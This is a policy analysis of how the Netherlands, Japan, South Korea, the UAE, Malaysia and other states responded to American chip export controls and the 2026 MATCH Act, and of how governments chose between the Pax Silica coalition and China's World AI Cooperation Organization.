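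The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need either American consent or a text issued without the United States. The guardrail on independent checks looks hardest to agree on, because in September the White House briefly tried to keep new American models from the British institute that would help with the checks. If the United States refuses that guardrail, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European members will have to decide whether to sign without American support, and the text would place more demands on American companies than the Paris statement did.

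## How allies responded to American chip controls

Matching American controls on chips and chipmaking machines can cost a country's largest companies billions, whereas signing the Manchester Compact would not reduce its exports. The Dutch company ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 percent in the United States, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Allies have mostly accepted the controls, but slowly, in rules that avoid naming China, and sometimes only after Washington had claimed the power to impose the same restriction itself.

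### How the controls work

Washington restricts advanced chips, the machines that make them, and some foreign goods made with American technology.

Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China processors above a certain computing power. When BIS set the first limit in October 2022, it counted both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best processors and sold those versions to China. A year later BIS stopped counting connection speed, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the new limit.

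Controls on chipmaking machines have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips, because a country with the right machines can make its own chips. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and the company has never shipped one to a Chinese chipmaker. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines can also produce fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips. Both kinds need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a government that stops this servicing can weaken a factory years after the sale.

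American export controls apply to foreign-made goods under two rules. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. BIS can lower that share to zero. The foreign direct product rule, which cut off Huawei's chip supply in 2020, covers goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts, so the United States can regulate a memory chip made in South Korea without South Korea's consent.

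| Date | Washington | Allies and partners |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls advanced chips, chipmaking machines and American staff who support Chinese factories | |
| 2023 | Reaches an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January; tightens its rules in October | Japan's controls start in July, Dutch ones in September |
| 2024 | Controls high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made machines in December, but exempts Japan and the Netherlands | The Netherlands controls older ASML models from September |
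| January to May 2025 | Issues and withdraws the diffusion rule | The EU objects; Gulf states negotiate for chips |
| July 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell China the H20 | Malaysia requires permits for re-exporting American AI chips |
| September to November 2025 | Extends sanctions to subsidiaries of listed companies, then suspends the rule | The Netherlands intervenes at Nexperia, then suspends its order |
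| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows sales of the stronger H200 to China | |
| April to December 2026 | Congress considers the MATCH Act, which would make allies match American controls | The Netherlands and other EU members object |

BIS used to revise its chip rules about once a year. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that BIS has made no substantive update since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening the rules. Most of the recent pressure to tighten them comes from Congress.

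### The Netherlands

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker, but after American lobbying it let the licence lapse. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on other chipmaking machines, but never published its text. That March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would require export licences for some advanced equipment. Her letter named neither China nor ASML. The rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covers immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from the NXT:2000i upwards, for any destination outside the EU.

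Leaving China's name out of the Dutch controls gives Beijing less to object to. It also suits EU law, which lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security. In April 2023, however, the Dutch general intelligence service, the AIVD, called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security, so the omission is weak evidence that the government saw no danger.

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan each adopted national rules on chipmaking machines outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls. The group decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it was unlikely to agree to control these machines. The national rules seem to contradict CSIS's argument that neither country can control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list.

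In October 2023 BIS went further than Dutch law by requiring ASML to get American permission to sell two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts. Around the end of the year the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for newer models that ASML was about to ship. In September 2024 it extended its own rule to the 1970i and 1980i, and in April 2025 it began controlling some measuring and inspection equipment.

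The Dutch gave up little additional trade with the September 2024 change because Washington already controlled the most sensitive of those sales. In return, ASML could again apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licenses. That December, BIS similarly exempted allies with suitable controls of their own from its new rule on foreign-made machines. Allies that expect the United States to control their exports anyway therefore have a reason to adopt their own controls first, whatever they think of China.

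ASML's annual reports for 2022 to 2024, with later figures from CSIS and from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, show how its Chinese business changed:

| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | About €8.8 billion | 27% |
| 2026 (company forecast) | | About 20% |

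The 2025 amount is CSIS's figure for China's share multiplied by the €32.7 billion total from Manufacturing Dive, which puts China's share at about 30 percent. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* gives 33 percent. The sources probably differ because some count only new machines and others include servicing.

Stockpiling explains only part of the rise in ASML's sales to China up to 2024, because ASML was also filling Chinese orders it had put off while other customers took priority. The Netherlands did give up some income, since ASML could not sell China its best machines, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The fall in sales since 2024 isn't a good measure of that loss, because part of the fall must come from the end of the stockpiling.

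Under the coding rule, the Netherlands adopted the American account on advanced machines, though without using the American wording. It probably would not have acted without the American requests that preceded both the EUV decision and the 2023 rule. This is still not a clear case of entrapment as the term has been adapted for technology, because that requires an ally to have little stake in the dispute, and the Dutch intelligence agency AIVD evidently thought the country had one.

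Servicing has been harder to settle. In 2024 American officials publicly urged allies to stop their companies from maintaining certain machines in China. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, reports that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands and that they need constant servicing. A servicing ban appeals to Washington because it would affect machines that are already in China. But it would require ASML to break arrangements with existing customers, who might then avoid buying from it again.

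### Nexperia and China's retaliation

The costliest episode for the Netherlands involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, rather than lithography. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them. This covered Nexperia, which belonged to Wingtech, a listed Chinese company. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

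On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive soon after. Within days Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short, and CSIS mentions shutdowns at Honda's factories in Mexico.

The Dutch government said it acted because of serious failures in how Nexperia was run, and denied that Washington was behind the decision. CSIS attributes the decision "in part" to American pressure, which seems the safest interpretation. The timing alone doesn't show whether American pressure played a role, because a minister worried about Chinese owners moving technology abroad would also have wanted to act before the American rule disrupted the company.

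Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 30 October, and Washington suspended the rule for a year. The Dutch suspended their own order on 19 November, but the dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued. The Netherlands had faced Chinese retaliation over a problem that an American rule had made urgent, and Washington then suspended that rule as a concession in its own negotiations. The episode came close to combining Snyder's two dangers, entrapment and abandonment.

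Beijing had also begun to copy the American method. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence, but it suspended this requirement as part of the truce. According to CSIS, new regulations in April 2026 brought China's export controls and anti-sanctions powers into a single framework. China is therefore better prepared to respond to allies that join the next round of controls than it was in 2023.

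### Japan and South Korea

Since 23 July 2023 Japan has required licences for 23 classes of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing material on them and etching it away. Exporters face lighter procedures for 42 friendly destinations, which do not include China. Ministers said the rule was not aimed at any particular country. The rule covers more kinds of equipment than the Dutch rule because Japanese companies make more kinds. Tokyo Electron, the largest of them, earned more than 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024.

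Japan's main worry was losing access to Chinese minerals. China started requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, nine days after the Japanese rule took effect. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned Tokyo that further limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines could lead to severe retaliation, and Toyota was among the companies that feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan had reason to take the warning seriously, since rare earth shipments from China had stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010.

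Japan did not relax its rule, but it was slow to extend it. CSIS describes Dutch and Japanese restrictions as "often discreet", partly to avoid retaliation, so the published rules probably understate what the two governments have asked of their companies. Japan also counts as adopting the American controls, again without saying so.

South Korea has written no comparable rule. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, China, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its working memory in Wuxi. The October 2022 controls threatened to stop both companies from upgrading these plants. BIS gave them a one-year waiver and then, in October 2023, an open-ended one. In August 2025 it announced that the open-ended waiver would expire at the end of the year, and the companies have since relied on yearly permission. CSIS confirms that they have received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV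 machines.

Tran treats South Korea as gaining from delaying its commitments. The yearly permissions make delay harder, because Washington can reopen the question every year and Seoul can't. Seoul has also left its companies to make decisions it would rather avoid. In 2023, when China barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's sales. A Korean vice-minister replied that the companies would decide for themselves.

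Because South Korea had no export rule matching the American one, the US Bureau of Industry and Security did not exempt it from the December 2024 controls, and Korean companies need an American licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China. This fits network coercion better than shared threat perception, because American law imposes the restriction directly. The coding rule therefore classifies South Korea as a country that dilutes the controls.

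Korean commercial interests are also mixed. CXMT and YMTC, China's largest memory makers, depend heavily on ASML's equipment. Cutting them off would weaken two competitors of Samsung and SK Hynix, but a ban broad enough to do that could also cover Korean-owned plants in China.

### Buyers: the diffusion rule, Malaysia and the Gulf

Most middle powers buy AI chips but don't make chips or the machines that produce them, so American controls threaten their supply rather than their exports. The diffusion rule of January 2025 put 18 allies in a top tier with nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, and barred China, Russia and about twenty other countries from buying them. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, and more if its government reached an agreement with Washington or the buyer met American security standards.

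The rule split American allies between the top and middle tiers. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence in 2024 than any other NATO member, was in the middle tier, as were Portugal and Greece. The day the rule was published, two European commissioners objected that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers also complained, though Leicht was right that the reaction was mild for a rule with such large consequences. Many governments may have expected the next administration to drop it.

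The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American law. Buyers no longer faced the rule's caps on American chips, but they had a new reason to avoid the main Chinese alternative. Washington went back to negotiating with each government separately.

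The Gulf states had been bargaining since October 2023, when BIS started requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, said late that year that it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best processors for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company.

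The UAE has no defence treaty with the United States, yet it gave up Chinese suppliers more fully than some allies did. Network coercion explains this better than fear of abandonment does. But the UAE also received an unusually good offer, and an ally with less money and fewer data centres to fill might have refused the same terms. Under the coding rule, the UAE is classed as adopting, with a note about the favourable offer.

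Malaysia did much less. Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has needed a permit and has had to notify the authorities 30 days ahead. Washington was then considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia because it suspected that some chips were being sent on to China. The permit rule addressed that complaint with little disruption to Malaysian companies, which could still buy chips and rent out computing power. The United States had no objection in principle to a permit rule, but its lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, which the permits don't cover. This is a form of dilution, and probably a sensible one for a country that trades heavily with both powers.

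| Government | What it did | What it gave up | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced lithography, later for older models and measuring equipment | Sales of ASML's best machines | Adopt, without naming China |
| Japan | Licences for 23 classes of equipment | Some sales, and safety from Chinese retaliation | Adopt, without naming China |
| South Korea | No matching rule; sought waivers for its Chinese plants | Mainly what American law already prohibits | Dilute |
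| UAE | Moved its leading AI company off Chinese hardware | Chinese suppliers, in exchange for American chips | Adopt, with compensation |
| Malaysia | Permits for re-exporting American AI chips | Paperwork and perhaps some transit trade | Dilute |

### Washington's own sales to China

While allies restricted their exporters, Washington relaxed some restrictions on American companies. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger processor, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, and in January BIS began reviewing those licences case by case. The H200 contains high-bandwidth memory, much of it made by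 SK Hynix. Korean companies need an American licence to sell the same memory to China separately.

Licensed sales of the H200 seem to have been small, partly because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it under licence but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, a rate of close to $10 billion a year. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill in Congress puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Nvidia is far larger and could lose its Chinese sales more easily, so a Dutch minister might reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales first.

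The US administration has argued that selling American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei, whereas selling China lithography machines helps it do without American chips and technology. Chips are also outdated within a few years, while a factory can use a good lithography machine for decades. On this view, selling chips and withholding machines are parts of the same policy.

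The argument that exports keep China dependent on foreign suppliers applies to chipmaking machines as well as chips. CSIS argues that Washington loses leverage the more it cuts exports that China needs. A machine that requires constant servicing arguably gives its supplier a longer hold over the customer than a chip does. Allies and Washington therefore disagree partly over how soon China could replace ASML. CSIS estimates that China produces about 1 percent of the lithography equipment it needs, which suggests that a cut-off would hurt it now. But China might not stay dependent if sales continued, because Beijing was already telling its chipmakers in December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment at home.

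The Netherlands and Japan kept their export controls after Washington relaxed its rules on chips, but this is only slight evidence that they believe in the threat. Both countries sell chipmaking machines, and Washington had not relaxed its rules on those, so they could not have loosened their own controls without a dispute.

American officials are also divided over chip controls. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted any door to China "slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's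 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An ally that adopts the view of Congress may end up stricter than the White House and lose sales to American companies.

### The MATCH Act

House members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out this procedure:

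1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the machines and parts that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
2. Diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to control it for the whole of China. They also ask them to refuse most exports to the listed factories and to require licences for servicing there.
3. After 240 days, which the Commerce secretary can extend once by up to 60, the agencies either certify that every ally has complied or name those that have not.
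4. The Commerce secretary then imposes American controls on equipment from the countries named. The agencies may lift these once an ally adopts its own, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The act would cover any foreign product that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology, which describes almost every modern machine. It would expire after five years. In its last step, Washington would claim jurisdiction and give it up when the ally legislates, which would make a general procedure of what happened with ASML's older models.

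Legislators have changed the terms several times:

| Version | Time for allies | Servicing |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, April 2026 | 150 days | Licence required, and officials refuse it |
| House committee, April 2026 | 240 days | Licence required |
| Text for the defence bill, December 2026 | 150 days | American permission required, with no outright ban |

The first version also named five Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and both large memory makers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a March draft, contains the harsher rule on servicing. The softening suggests that objections had some effect, but it is unclear whose objections mattered, since American technology companies also lobbied against the bills.

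The bill's sponsors argue that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies sell China the tools that American companies can't. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls this "backfilling" and says the bill would create a level playing field. The argument concerns both American toolmakers' sales and Chinese power, and some allies will mainly notice the concern about sales. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied that European controls work and that there is no leakage, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays a POLITICO story. He means that companies obey the existing rules, while the sponsors object to sales that those rules allow.

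The Dutch object to the MATCH Act, a US bill to restrict ASML's exports, mostly because they want to make that decision themselves. In June, ministers were in Washington over the bill for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The government formally rejected it in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In December, Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US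 Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Šefčovič said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own exporters to consider, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts.

None of these governments disputes that China should be denied the most advanced machines, and the EU offered to coordinate more closely with Washington. Under the coding rule, they are diluting the American account because they accept the danger but refuse the heaviest new burden. CSIS notes that European governments may fear American tariffs, or the loss of weapons and intelligence, if they don't comply. It also doubts that BIS could negotiate an alternative in time, since the bureau has lost experienced staff and cut back its contacts with foreign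 governments.

The Dutch case tests the common advice that middle powers should control something Washington needs. Winter-Levy argues that a strong position in the supply chain can make the United States reluctant to cut a country off. No ally has a stronger position than the Netherlands, and it has probably helped the Dutch win exemptions and time. But controlling a chokepoint also gives Washington a reason to want control of it, and the Dutch position has made ASML the main foreign target of the bill.

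On 3 December Scott agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, along with two chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips abroad. If all three pass, Dutch ministers will find it harder to complain that Washington spares its own companies, although selling the H200 to China would remain legal.

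The bill may still be delayed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the bill too broad to include in the defence bill without changes. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it. If Congress passes the current text before the end of the year, the 150 days will end around the end of May 2027. By then the Dutch government would have to adopt the controls itself or let American officials decide what ASML may sell and repair in China.

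## Joining Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization, or both

The MATCH Act would let Washington impose controls on allies that failed to adopt their own. Pax Silica instead relies on governments to sign on. In its first months, a government could sign without visibly giving anything up, so signing was poor evidence of its view of China. That began to change in the summer of 2026, after China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization and Kazakhstan joined both groups.

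### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. Signatories promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the text as non-binding.

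The declaration aims to "reduce coercive dependencies", and Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks it heavily implies that China is doing the coercing. Washington hopes the coalition will lead to joint projects and export controls, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. Signing therefore doesn't commit a government to export controls, but it brings that government into meetings where American officials can ask for them. Some companies are already preparing for stricter demands. In February 2026 G42, the Emirati company that had given up Chinese hardware, announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026).

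Pax Silica offers members industrial zones, training and easier shipping. At a summit in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed the coalition, announced a planned economic security zone in Kazakhstan, a curriculum written with Stanford University, and PaxPass, an application for moving AI-related goods across borders more quickly (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026).

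Pax Silica has little public money behind it. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no records showing how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the public grant listing showed total funding of zero. By comparison, a deal involving Nvidia to build data centres in Kazakhstan is worth up to $10 billion, forty times the planned fund. Members probably care more about export licences and deals with American companies than about anything the coalition itself pays for.

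In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the grouping is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. The grouping has produced two further texts, which not all members have signed.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on AI supply chains |
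| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | To favour growth over strict AI rules |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | To protect sensitive technology together |

The AI Opportunity Statement concerns regulation as much as supply chains. Its signatories commit to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agree to help venture capital move across borders and to explore exporting AI systems together. Bahrain signed this statement although it is not among the known signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration. A signatory that later passed strict rules for developers would be breaking this commitment, but the State Department would have little to enforce, since it presents the statement as a "common purpose" and "shared vision".

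The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November comes closer to a security commitment. It covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China, and proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes them as treating the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour.

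The signatories appear to be the first ten governments to join Pax Silica, and they signed at an event called a "Founders Retreat". Germany and the Netherlands are therefore probably missing because of the guest list, and their absence is not evidence that either refused. The selection suggests that Washington has begun to build an inner group inside a coalition that had grown quickly and somewhat loosely.

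### What China's organisation asks

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. There, 29 states signed an agreement to create an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in the city. Its broad aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

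President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence made it easier for governments to join without appearing to take China's side.

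In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu 2026). Nine more states have presumably signed since July on the same terms as the first 29, although the ministry may be counting differently. Guo also announced that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, and described China as taking the lead in doing so. WAICO's practical work had barely begun, and Guo promised to focus on building capacity in poorer countries.

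WAICO is the heavier legal commitment, because its members create an organisation by treaty, whereas Pax Silica's members only sign declarations. But WAICO's published aims don't require members to stop buying from anyone, and the policies that American officials attach to Pax Silica's declarations are much more demanding.

Most of what Beijing offers doesn't depend on membership either. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Tang, 2026), cites figures from the research group AidData showing that China has given official grants or loans for projects that involve AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, about twice the number of WAICO's members. For a country like Kenya or Ghana, joining mainly adds a seat in a body whose members may write standards. Chinese models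 may become harder to get, however. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, in The Next Web, cites a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the best ones.

### Who has joined what

Sources disagree about Pax Silica's size. Jewish Insider gives 22 signatories after the June summit, and Tanner and colleagues give 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, gives 25 by August. The count of 24 holds up when the names are added together:

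- The seven founders signed in December 2025.
- Qatar and the UAE followed in January, India in February and the Philippines in April.
- Finland, Norway and Sweden had joined by the June summit, and appear in the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).
- Ten more joined around the summit, according to Tanner and colleagues. Four were European (the EU itself, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five Latin American (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina). The tenth was Kazakhstan.

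The twenty-fifth may be Italy, which Helberg had said would join soon.

WAICO's membership is harder to reconstruct. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, names six founders from outside Africa and Asia and counts ten from Africa and twelve from Asia. At most one of the original 29 is unaccounted for, which leaves almost no room for a Western ally.

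| Position | Known members |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica, including the San Francisco Declaration | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar, UAE |
| Pax Silica, without the San Francisco Declaration | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Philippines, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama |
| Both | Kazakhstan |
| WAICO only | China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and others |
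| Neither | Canada; France, except through the EU; Taiwan, which endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement |

None of the American allies in Pax Silica has joined WAICO. This is consistent with fear of abandonment, since allies could lose American protection, but it is weak evidence. WAICO mainly offers help with building capacity, which Japan and Germany don't need, and they would probably have stayed out even if Washington had never objected. Singapore, India, Qatar and the UAE, which aren't treaty allies, have also stayed out.

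### The letter that Washington drafted

On 14 August 2026, Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". They called a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

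The draft letter based its demand on the Pax Silica Declaration, but its addressees included governments that had signed only the looser statement on AI opportunity. Either the drafters regarded the two texts as one commitment, or they wanted to warn possible members before they joined. The letter would also have attached an obligation to the declaration, which governments had signed partly because it was non-binding.

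No public evidence shows that the department sent the letter, and it declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". In October, however, it made much the same demand in an on-the-record statement to the Associated Press. The draft letter ruled out *membership* of rival initiatives, whereas the October statement was about countries "substantively engaging" in them. A government could argue that sending a junior official to Shanghai once a year isn't substantive. The softer wording may have been deliberate, since it allows Washington to keep a member it doesn't want to lose.

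China's embassy in Washington responded to the draft by opposing the politicisation of trade and technology, and said such moves "serve no one's interests". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and said their own companies would lose markets if China were excluded. The argument about markets has some force for exporters such as ASML and SK Hynix, but much less for governments that mainly buy AI.

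The analyst Rui Ma thought the letter might hurt Washington more than it helped, because other countries would see the United States using access as a weapon while China promoted open technology. Beijing's reported plans to restrict its own models weaken that contrast. But critics who accuse Washington of monopoly can still cite a written American demand for exclusivity.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres, so the United States and China both have reasons to work with it. In addition to its data centre deal with Nvidia, it received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025, according to its own officials.

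Kazakhstan's membership in both groups passes most of the test for hedging. By staying in WAICO, the country risks losing its place in Pax Silica, including the planned economic zone. Both memberships address the danger of depending on one power for AI technology and the rules that govern it. The decision also looks deliberate rather than the result of poor coordination between ministries, since the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to both signings, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch.

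If Washington withdrew its cooperation, Kazakhstan could still run Chinese open-weight models, but it would have hardly any substitute for American hardware. A data centre valley built around Nvidia chips would depend on American licences for new ones. Huawei makes too few processors to replace them on that scale, and WAICO doesn't supply any. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, describes the country's position as "very precarious".

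Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July, a month before the draft letter became public, so under the coding rule joining was not resistance to a known demand. Staying in after the October statement counts as mild resistance. Staying may also be quite safe, because expelling Kazakhstan would lose Washington a supplier of the minerals it created Pax Silica to secure, and great powers tend to tolerate hedging by states they value. The Next Web treats Kazakhstan as the test of whether the threat has any force. By early December, Washington had not publicly carried out the threat.

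### Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines

Southeast Asian governments have responded to Pax Silica in at least three ways, and the lists of members hide some of the differences.

Singapore was a founder and also signed the San Francisco Declaration, but opinion there leans towards China. In the 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singaporean research institute, 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents chose China when asked which power their region should side with if forced, up from 47.1 percent in 2025. ISEAS surveys mainly professionals and officials rather than the general public. Simanjuntak attributes the result to trade with China and anxiety about American tariffs. On defence, Singapore is closer to Washington. American forces use its air and naval bases, and the two countries have held a joint exercise since 1981.

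Simanjuntak says signing lets Singapore stay in favour with both powers without giving up much. That explains why Washington would be pleased, but the benefit to Beijing is less clear, except that the text requires little of Singapore.

Singapore has also said it is considering WAICO. If it joined, it would have two opposing measures addressing the same risk and would have accepted American displeasure to get the second, so it would meet the test as well as Kazakhstan does. For now it belongs only to Pax Silica. Its trade with China doesn't count as the second measure, because trade and AI security are separate sectors. The exclusivity demand is aimed at countries that keep the option of joining both, and Singapore is a much more valuable partner than most others that might be tempted to do so.

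Indonesia did the opposite. It is a founding member of WAICO and has not signed Pax Silica, so the table puts it with Russia and Cuba. But in February 2026 it signed a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States that covers critical minerals. Simanjuntak describes such agreements, which Malaysia and Cambodia also signed, as binding. Indonesia has therefore made a firmer promise to Washington than most Pax Silica members have.

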